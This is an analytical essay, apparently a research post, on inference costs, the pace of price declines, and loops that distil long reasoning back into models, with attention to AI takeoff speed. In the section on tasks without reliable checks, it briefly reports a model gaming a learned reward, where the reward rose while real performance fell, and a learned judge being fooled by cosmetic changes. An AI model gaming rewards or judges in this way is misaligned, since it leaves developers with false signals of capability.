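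The gap arises mainly because Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the economists' indexes cover the range of models on sale. Models already on the market tend to keep their list prices, and two heavily used ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after launching at promotional prices. Buyers save money by switching to newer models. A laboratory choosing a model to run thousands of AI researchers would presumably switch at once, so Roodman's figure is closer to the fall in prices it would experience.

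But that laboratory would run its own models, so it would pay the cost of computing, not the market price. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium until others catch up. A shrinking premium lowers the price customers pay but doesn't help the company's own research budget.

### How long a thousandfold gap lasts

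If a result costs G times what a buyer can pay today, and its price falls by a factor of f each year, the buyer can afford it after log(G) / log(f) years.

| Yearly fall in price | 10 times too expensive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Epoch gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold each year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

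A constant rate is a simplification, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines evenly between those two figures and then stays at the lower one, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years. A thousandfold gap then closes after about 2.7 years, the same as with a steady 13-fold annual fall. The slowdown matters more for larger gaps. A millionfold gap would take about seven years to close, instead of five and a half.

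### The forecast for o3

Ord's January 2025 forecast about OpenAI's o3 provides a test of these rates. A preview version of o3 had just scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people find easy. In his essay for Forethought, Ord put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. He used Epoch's estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year and that compute became 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these would cut the cost about fourfold a year and close the thousandfold gap in about five years. His best guess was that an AI would beat o3's score at human cost in less than six years.

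ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives somewhat different costs. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), updated in December 2025 with the price of a later OpenAI model, lists a cost of $4,560 a puzzle for the 87.5% result and about $5 for a person. For that score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. With six attempts, it scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle.

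By the middle of 2025, models cost less than people but scored lower than o3 had. GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the puzzles at $0.51 each, and xAI's Grok 4 solved about 68% at about $1 each, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% in July 2026 at "a negligible cost per task". Small models reached similar scores within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an updated GPT-5.6 Luna at 90.7% in July and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, at 87.5% in August.

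The fall in price that Ord estimated would take five years therefore took about a year and a half. If "negligible" means anything below the $5 that a person costs, the price of o3's score fell more than 900-fold in about 19 months, or more than 70-fold a year. That is close to the 75-fold rate that Roodman and Bye report for newly reached levels of performance. Ord had warned that gains in training efficiency might be a poor guide to inference. His fourfold rate proved too low because it left out the savings from shorter reasoning and from models that no longer needed a thousand attempts.

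The flat slope of o3's curve helps explain why the price fell so fast. Going from six attempts to 1,024 took 172 times the compute and added less than 12 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. A new model that scored 12 points higher with six attempts would reach 87.5% at 1/172 of the price. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, and a better model adds d points at every level of compute, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^(d/b). Ten extra points reduce the compute needed about twofold on o1's thinking line, where b is 30, but almost eightyfold on the o3 curve.

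The diminishing returns that Ord describes make the first version of a result very expensive, but they also make its price fall quickly once models improve. For the same reason, a large fall in price can come from a small improvement in ability. A 13-fold fall corresponds to 33 points on the o1 line but only about 6 on the o3 curve.

### What small models lose

Epoch cautions that models may need some minimum number of parameters to be capable agents, however well developers train them, in which case prices would fall more slowly as small models approached that size. It also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, failing more easily on unfamiliar tasks. These models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so measurements based on benchmarks may overstate the fall in prices.

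The later ARC-AGI tests give some idea of how big this problem is. ARC Prize designed each version to be harder for AI than the last.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | not listed |

Anthropic's small model Haiku scores within ten points of Fable on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, but solves almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, the newest. Judging by ARC-AGI-1 alone would therefore suggest that most of Fable's abilities are available at a small model's price. Brittleness may not fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July and small models may be some months behind. The small models also don't look worse than o3. ARC Prize expected the o3 preview to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large compute budget, while Qwen3.8-27B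 scored 42.4%. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles, so o3's original score had some help too.

A related worry is contamination, where benchmark questions end up in the training data and models score higher than their ability warrants. When Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the measured decline of 0.73. A price index can be wrong even when the ranking is right, because it also depends on how far apart the models are in quality.

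Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling during the period he could measure, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. This seems to contradict Roodman, whose figures include the cost of every token. The results probably differ, again, because Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while buyers were moving to models that think for longer. Nobody has yet shown a 13-fold yearly fall in price for open-ended work, which is also harder to buy at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

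### The rising price of the best

The price of each level of performance can fall while the price of the best available performance rises. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes both trends in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Longer thinking makes the top scores more expensive, but the same scores soon become cheap. The GPT-5.6 family shows the pattern at a single date. On Artificial Analysis's index, its cheapest model, Luna, scored 51, and its most expensive, Sol, scored 59 at five times the cost per task.

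In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asks how much of the growth in AI models' time horizons came from spending more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon had grown exponentially for seven years. Over the same years, the number of parameters in the leading models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they wrote per task about 100,000-fold.

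Ord starts from a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with the money spent on a task. Dividing the cost by the horizon gives an hourly rate. Each model has a sweet spot, the task length at which this rate is lowest. Beyond it, the horizon grows proportionally less than spending, until the curve is almost flat. Ord marks a saturation point where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%.

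At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). Near the limits of their ability, Grok 4 costs $13 an hour and o3 costs $350, which is well above the $120 that the chart assumes for a human engineer. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore costs almost 25 times as much, though it is less than three times as long.

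Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects growing expenditure, and practical use will fall further behind what is possible in principle.

Ord's evidence is weaker than his prices for individual models suggest. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an especially expensive model, and Ord thinks the true figures could be several times lower. He had few models to compare and did not plot their hourly rates against release dates. His method also tends to overstate hourly costs, because it divides a spending limit by the model's horizon. The same limit applies to every task in the test, and it must be high enough for tasks longer than the horizon, since successes on those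 tasks help determine the horizon. The resulting rate is therefore higher than what the model would spend per hour on a typical task of that length.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) supports the general picture with other data. It estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. It also links about half of the progress on GPQA to higher spending.

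These two rates determine how quickly somebody with a fixed budget can follow the frontier. Suppose that each new level of performance costs g times as much at its first appearance as the level reached a year before, and that every level then becomes cheaper by a factor f each year. The wait until a new level becomes affordable grows by log(g) / log(f) years with every year of frontier progress. Affordable performance therefore advances at this fraction of the frontier's speed:

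log(f) / (log(f) + log(g))

| Yearly fall in the price of fixed performance | Frontier cost rises 3-fold a year | Frontier cost rises 18-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 59% | 36% |
| 10-fold | 68% | 44% |
| 13-fold | 70% | 47% |

On these figures, Ord is right that what is affordable falls further behind what is possible, but it still advances at between a third and two thirds of the frontier's speed, or slightly more. The real fraction is probably higher, because the assumption of a fixed budget is too strict. Buyers will pay more per task for an agent that can complete a week's work than for one that can complete an hour's, because it is worth more to them. Only the rise in cost beyond the rise in value should count towards g.

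For takeoff, how long prices take to fall matters as much as the fact that they are falling. The first AI able to do a top researcher's job will be a frontier system, and its developer will have to run it at frontier cost. Even a 13-fold yearly fall cuts the price by slightly less than half in three months. At that rate, the high cost would be temporary in a takeoff that lasts several years. In one that lasts a few months, the first systems would have to do most of their work at close to their original cost, unless they also found ways to lower it faster.

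## The view that long thinking can be trained back into the model

A laboratory does not have to wait for prices to fall if it can turn long thinking into training data. It would have its best model think at length about many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, train the next model to reach those answers quickly, and repeat with the new model. Most of the expense of long thinking would then fall on training, which the developer pays for once.

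Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made this case in a January 2025 comment quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Branwen wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is "to generate training data for the next model". In Branwen's account, once o1 reaches a right answer, developers can cut the dead ends out of its reasoning and train o3 on the clean version. A month later, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) described the same loop in more detail and traced it to a program that plays Go.

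### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During play, a search procedure calls the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The search finds better moves than the network alone, but uses far more computation. In each round of training, the program played 25,000 games with search, and the network was then adjusted to predict the moves the search had favoured and the eventual winner. The improved network guided the search in the next round, which found even better moves.

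Ord calls the search step amplification and, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls the training step distillation. Christiano described the loop in 2017, as did Thomas Anthony and colleagues, independently of DeepMind.

Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games. Its Elo rating with search was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network's rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

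The network still needed search after training in this loop. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Progress stopped because the network could no longer get better at predicting the search's output, even though it still played far better with search than without it.

For language models, Ord suggested starting from something like GPT-4o, amplifying it with long reasoning, training a new model to give the final answer without the reasoning, and then repeating the process. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs, so this could speed up progress considerably. But Ord thought it "not at all clear" that it would work. The process might plateau early, need many more parameters each round, take too many rounds, or require years of engineering. Ord also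 told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each time developers make the chain of thought ten times longer, models become incoherent unless they are trained with a lot of RL to stay on track.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried a search method like AlphaGo's but had trouble scaling it up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, and that the model meant to judge unfinished answers was very hard to train. Reasoning models instead improve their answers by using long chains of thought.

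### Illustration: when distillation pays for itself

Take the cost of a short answer as one unit, and suppose that a long answer costs 30, in line with Ord's estimate for Anthropic's first reasoning model. A developer pays a fixed bill of F units to train a model that gives equally good answers at the short length. Answering n questions costs 30n units with long thinking and F + n units after distillation. The two are equal when

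n = F / 29

A bill of 29 million units therefore pays for itself after a million questions.

The total compute required depends mostly on how many attempts fail the check. Suppose the developer wants 800,000 good answers, about the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Each attempt takes 30 units of compute. Training on a short answer takes about three units, because training uses about three times as much compute per token as running the model.

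| Share of attempts that pass the check | Training bill, in units | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 million | 0.9 million |
| 10% | 242 million | 8 million |
| 1% | 2.4 billion | 83 million |

These are small numbers for a popular model. Ord roughly estimates that a commercial frontier model usually answers more than 10 billion questions over its lifetime.

Distillation saves less if the short answers are worse. If a share q of them fail and the user then runs the long version, each question saves 29 − 30q units on average. When half of them fail, breaking even takes about twice as many questions. The user also needs some way to notice the failures. The saving is least certain for a problem that comes up only once, such as a new theorem, because distillation helps there only if what the model learned from other problems carries over.

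### Illustration: a curve that shifts every round

On the o1 thinking line, a model scores 20% with one unit of thinking and gains 30 points for each tenfold increase. Now suppose that each round of the loop lets the next model reach any given score with half the thinking, and that every round costs the same. After n rounds, a model that thinks for C units scores

S = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(C × 2ⁿ)

The logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to n, so each round adds the same 9 points for the same amount of compute, at least on the straight part of the line. Six rounds take the score from 20% to 74% with no more thinking per question than at the start. Longer thinking alone would need 64 times the compute on every question to reach 74%.

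That result depends on the shift being the same size in every round. The next table gives the total gain in points if the shift stays constant, if round n adds 9/n points, and if the gain halves every round.

| Rounds | Constant shift | Gain of 9/n points | Gain halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 36 | 19 | 17 |
| 6 | 54 | 22 | 18 |

If round n adds 9/n points, the total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is the same log-linear pattern, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of rounds by the same factor. If the gain instead halves each round, the total never exceeds about 18 points.

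The compute needed for each further gain also rises if every round produces the same shift but takes twice as much compute as the last, perhaps because the model needs harder problems and more attempts at each. Every doubling of total training compute then adds 9 points, as a doubling of thinking does on the o1 line, though the developer would spend the training compute only once.

### What a single round achieves

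DeepSeek compared distillation with direct RL. It trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's 800,000 samples, without applying RL to them. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Qwen, RL alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B Qwen, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
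| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Creating the training data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price that DeepSeek assumes. Training R1 and its precursor R1-Zero cost another $284,000. The total is well below the estimate of about $1 million that Epoch AI used. Once a laboratory has a strong reasoning model, passing its ability on to smaller ones is cheap. But the small models learned from R1's full chains of thought and still write long ones, so they save money through their small size rather than shorter thinking. None of them outscored R1 on these tests.

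R1's training included one round of this loop. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 generate many candidate answers, kept the best, mixed them with other data and used them for the next stage of training. That stage raised the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems from 30.4% to 33.2% and left the score on medium ones almost unchanged. The gain is small, though the stage also served to improve the model's writing and other general skills.

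Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), which announced a reasoning model, provides evidence that long thinking can become short thinking. Meta's RL rewarded correct answers but penalised thinking time. On AIME and other problems, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led to what Meta calls thought compression, in which the model solved problems with far fewer tokens. Afterwards its solutions grew longer again and its performance improved further. This resembles amplification, distillation and a second amplification within one training run, although Meta did not design it as a loop and describes only one such cycle.

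*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) produced a similar sequence on purpose in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers first trained the model to revise its own attempts, which made its answers longer and added many explicit corrections. They then used the revising model as a teacher. They gave the teacher a first attempt and whether it was right, and trained the student to write the better answer directly. Answers became shorter again, with fewer corrections. Gains levelled off during this phase but resumed once the researchers replaced the teacher with the improved student.

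If laboratories are already training long thinking back into their models, the models should be getting better at solving problems in a single pass through the network, without written reasoning. According to Epoch AI, this ability appears to be growing exponentially. But RL does not seem to drive the trend, and Epoch sees little evidence that more RL lets models do more steps of reasoning in each pass. Reasoning transcripts in the pretraining data could be contributing, and that would count as distillation. However, other improvements in pretraining could produce the same growth.

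### Whether gains persist over several rounds

The clearest multi-round success comes from *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games from a one-paragraph brief. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 111 briefs, and a program kept the games that launched without errors. The researchers then started again from the base model and trained it on those games and a fixed set of reference projects. They tested each version on kinds of game absent from the training data.

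*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model had to find short programs that transform text, given a few examples of input and output. An exact check confirmed which programs worked, and each new version trained only on the previous version's successes. Strozzi measured how often at least one of eight attempts worked.

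| Experiment | Gain in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, games, 14B model | 4.8 points | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, games, 8B model | 2.7 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, programming problems, 4B model | 5.3 | 2.6 | not run |
| Strozzi, easier text tasks | 6.4 | 2.3 | not run |
| Strozzi, harder text tasks | 3.2 | 3.9 | not run |

The growing gains on games are partly an effect of the percentage scale, because the launch rate started near the flat bottom of the S-curve, at 8.8% for the larger model and 3.5% for the smaller one. Odds, the number of successes per failure, give a fairer comparison. They rose 1.6-fold, 2.8-fold and 1.6-fold in successive rounds for the larger model, and 1.8-fold, 1.6-fold and 2.0-fold for the smaller one. Neither series slows down, although the number of attempts per round stayed fixed. On four tasks that the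 starting model never solved in 32 attempts, it would need 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the final model, which corresponds to about a threefold gain per round.

A game can launch and still be bad, so a separate judge, not used in training, assessed the games. By its measure, the number that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred attempts, in gains of 2.4, 5.0 and 2.0.

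Strozzi also defines compounding differently from Zhou and colleagues. For Zhou and colleagues, a loop compounds if each round's gain adds to the last. Strozzi requires the gains to accelerate, or the trained model to solve problems that the starting model cannot solve even with many attempts. The text experiment failed by that standard. The trained model did better with eight attempts per problem, but the starting model did better with 64 in all four repetitions. Training made the model more likely to solve problems it had rarely solved before, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve.

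The constant shift in the illustration would fail Strozzi's test for acceleration but would be enough to escape log-linear returns. The comparison at 64 attempts gives more reason to doubt the loop. If training only concentrates a model on answers it could already find, it cannot save more attempts in total than the starting model would have needed, and the shift must eventually shrink to zero. Whether RL gets past this limit is a question about RL in general.

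How researchers build the teacher also affects the result. In *LoOPSD* (2026), the teacher is the same model with part of its network run repeatedly, which gives it extra computation without extra text. The student learns to match it in the normal way, and the researchers then build a new teacher from the student. After six rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 50.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with only 128 tokens of thinking. The same number of training steps with a teacher without the repetition brought it to 26.4%.

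*Ask to Distill* (2026) used the same larger model as the teacher in every round and changed only the practice questions as the student improved. The first round produced a large gain. The second added 0.29 points and the third 0.15, which closely fits the halving pattern. A fixed teacher can pass on only a limited amount, so this result is little evidence about a loop in which the teacher also improves.

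Some reported gains from self-distillation may also be weaker than they look. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two popular methods in which the teacher is the same model with access to extra information, such as a reference solution. The solution barely changed the teacher's predictions, and one method's gains in science and tool use did not carry over to other subjects. Both methods strengthen the teacher with extra information rather than longer thinking, so the loop of training long thinking back into the model could work even if they do not.

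### Tasks without a reliable check

Branwen doubted that o1's method would work far beyond mathematics and code, because most tasks have nothing like the rules of Go, which settle who won. DeepSeek could check answers well with fixed rules or with a model that compares each answer with a known solution, but found that neither method extends easily to open-ended writing. When DeepSeek trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

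In the game experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a lenient check by repeating the first round with one that only opened each project. It accepted 887 of 888 attempts, though only 73 of those would have launched cleanly, and the gain disappeared. A learned judge was also easy to fool. Replacing plain rectangles with randomly chosen pictures raised its score for artwork 1.8-fold.

But a check does not have to recognise every good answer. On programming problems, training on data in which only half the answers were correct produced about half the gain of fully correct data (3.6 points against 7.4). Discarding three quarters of the correct answers, with the amount of training data held constant, caused no measurable loss. A laboratory without a perfect check can therefore use a very strict one and generate more attempts. In the break-even illustration, this lowers the pass rate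 and raises the cost of training, but a widely used model could easily recover that cost.

A model might even do the checking itself. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several solutions to questions that have no known answers, checks them using a series of prompts, and trains on those that pass. Ord proposed something similar for essays, with several rounds of editing and a final selection for originality and lack of errors. But a model may accept the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and each round of training would then reinforce them.

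### Loss of variety and lack of room

A model that trains on its own output can come to produce fewer distinct solutions, which leaves later rounds less to choose from. *SPECTRUM* (2026) followed a code-writing model through five rounds of self-distillation, in which it trained on its own unselected answers. The variety of correct programs in 64 samples fell to 66.4% of its starting level, a loss of about 8% per round. A modified training method kept 89.9%, a loss of about 2% per round. If those rates continued for 20 rounds, ordinary self-distillation would keep 19% of the original variety and the modified method 65%.

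Selecting answers with a good check seems to help too. In the game experiment, the number of training briefs with at least one working game rose from 48 to 77 to 101 over three rounds of data collection, with almost no duplicates. Strozzi also found that the training data became more varied each round.

Model size may be a harder limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on. If the student has to grow each round, as Ord feared, every token takes more compute to generate, so a round that halves the length of the thinking but doubles the number of parameters saves no compute.

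Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it does not represent the organisation's views. He looks for signs of the loop in public data. Models are getting smaller relative to the size that Chinchilla's scaling law recommends, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's set of tests at a given score has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a weighted estimate that leaves out an outlier. Both trends make reasoning transcripts cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but that it is impossible to tell from the data whether laboratories are running it.

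In the same data, scores rise at every level of thinking from one half-year to the next, with no consistent change in how steeply they rise with more tokens. Repeatedly training long thinking back into the model would produce this pattern if it worked, but so would better pretraining or better data.

### A measurement that would settle the question

A laboratory could test the loop by running ten or more rounds from one base model, keeping the number of parameters and the amount of thinking per answer constant. After each round, it would measure the factor by which the new model has reduced the thinking needed to reach a given score on unfamiliar tasks. It would then divide the logarithm of that factor by the compute used in the round, including failed attempts and checks. If the result stays steady across rounds, the same amount of compute keeps producing the same proportional reduction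 in thinking. If it keeps falling, each further reduction of that size takes more compute.

The number of rounds matters because different kinds of slowdown look alike at first. In the illustration, gains of 9/n points in round n and gains that halve each round produce totals less than one point apart after three rounds, but about eight points apart after ten. None of the language-model experiments above goes beyond six rounds, and most use models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

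The laboratory would also need to give the starting model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each test problem, to find out whether later versions solve any that the starting model could not. And it should train the same starting model with ordinary RL, using the same total compute, because a loop that improves the model steadily but no faster than RL would give developers little reason to expect a quicker takeoff.

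## Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of thinking, and where it stops

The three views differ on what long thinking will cost, but they all start from its log-linear returns. Much of this pattern comes from the mix of problems in the tests. A typical test includes problems a model solves easily and problems it almost never solves, and each tenfold increase in compute brings another band of harder problems within reach. The effect is easiest to calculate when a model simply makes many separate attempts at each problem.

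### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance that all of k tries fail is

(1 − p)^k

which falls exponentially as k grows. If p is 10%, the chance of failure is 35% after 10 tries and 0.003% after 100. On a single problem, then, returns to extra tries are not logarithmic at all. The model will probably fail while k is well below 1/p and almost certainly succeed once k is well above it.

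The problems on a test vary widely in p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one try. After 100 tries, the model has almost certainly solved a problem with a p of 10%. It has a 63% chance of having solved one with a p of 1%, and only about a 10% chance for one with a p of 0.1%. With 1,000 tries, it has about the same chances on problems with a p one-tenth as large. If every tenfold range of p contains the same number of problems, every tenfold increase in tries raises the share of the test solved by the same amount.

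For an exact example, let p range from 1 in 10,000 up to 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. As long as k is well below 10,000, the share of problems that the model solves is very nearly

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / 9.2

where 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. The kth try adds 1/k as much as the first, and the sum grows like the logarithm of k. One try solves about 11% of the problems, 10 tries solve 32%, 100 tries solve 56% and 1,000 tries solve 80%. Ten thousand tries solve 98%, and the line flattens because few problems are left.

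The slope depends on how widely difficulty varies. Here p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, covers four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in tries solves about another quarter of the test. If p covered eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would solve only about another eighth. A model that is ten times as likely to solve each hard problem in one try needs a tenth as many tries for a given score, but its line is no steeper.

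### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 tries at each problem. It counted a problem as solved if any try was right, a measure known as coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in tries. The best system at the time solved 43% with one try.

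Much weaker models gained too. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. But extra tries don't help when p is effectively zero. Eight Pythia models solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 tries at each.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of tries and found that models from the same family had S-curves with the same slope but different horizontal positions. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore took about the same multiple of tries for each model. This follows from the arithmetic if a better model multiplies every small p by the same factor.

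The curves also presented a puzzle. Failure on each problem should fall exponentially, but the averages over whole tests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved it by examining problems one at a time. On 128 mathematics problems, each problem followed the exponential rule, and a small number of very hard ones slowed the average. They proved that, for large k,

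−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that, under mild conditions, only such a density gives this result. A smaller b means that more of the test consists of nearly hopeless problems. The even logarithmic spread in the example has a density proportional to 1/p, which is the limiting case of b = 0. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law from a similar assumption about difficulty.

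This explains the slow average but not why difficulty varies so widely. An appendix to *DecompRL* (2026) offers one interpretation. It measures a problem's difficulty by the logarithm of the number of tries it needs. The coverage curve then shows the share of problems below each level of difficulty, and the formula above corresponds to a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random quantities. A problem might have several kinds of difficulty, and the worst one might determine how many tries it needs. At its steepest, the curve gains about 85 × b percentage points per tenfold increase in tries, or about 25 points when b is 0.3.

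### What an imperfect checker costs

Coverage assumes a perfect checker, which always picks out a right answer if there is one. Proof checkers and software tests come close, but many questions have nothing like them. To see how much this matters, suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a small fraction of wrong ones at random, and that the user takes the first answer it accepts. On the test in the example, the share of problems that end with a right answer would be:

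| Tries allowed per problem | Perfect checker | Accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers | Accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 31% |
| 100 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 72% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 74% | 50% |

On the hardest problems, where p is 1 in 10,000, the weaker checker lets through about a hundred wrong answers for every right one, so with more tries it usually accepts a wrong answer before a right one. Making the checker ten times stricter raises the accuracy ceiling by about 24 percentage points.

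Brown and colleagues found such a ceiling when they had no automatic way to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems and chose among its answers by majority vote, by a learned scoring model, or by both. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that the model reaches only once in a thousand tries. OpenAI's scoring function for o1 worked better, so this ceiling reflects the selection methods of the time.

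Automatic checks also have faults. In the same study, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. The tests for 35 of 122 programming contest problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### One long chain of thought

A model that starts over loses everything it learned on the previous try. In a long chain of thought, it can keep a partial result, notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete try succeeds about once in 1,000, so a model that always starts over needs roughly 10,000 steps. If it can recognise a wrong step and redo only that step, it needs about 20.

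With both methods, the score can still climb gradually on a logarithmic chart, because more compute lets the model finish longer tasks. On a test whose tasks have between 2 and 20 steps, a model that redoes single steps needs from 4 to 40 steps of work, a range of one order of magnitude. A model that starts over needs from 8 steps to 21 million, which is more than six orders of magnitude. The first model's line is about six times as steep, but a reader could see this only if both lines were on the same chart.

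The o1 chart had no such comparison. In his essay for Forethought, Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he found little evidence for this in OpenAI's data. He asked developers to plot the performance of brute force and humans alongside that of their models.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later made part of that comparison. The tests, run at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens. Models could submit many answers within a run, and counted as solving a problem if any answer was right.

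| Test | One run | Ten runs, same total tokens | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

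The scores are averages at the largest budget for each test. HealthBench awards partial credit, so its figures here are the share of runs that beat the median score. On the three tests that require tools, splitting the tokens among ten runs helped only near the largest budgets. At smaller budgets, a single run did better because each of the ten shorter runs had too few tokens to get far.

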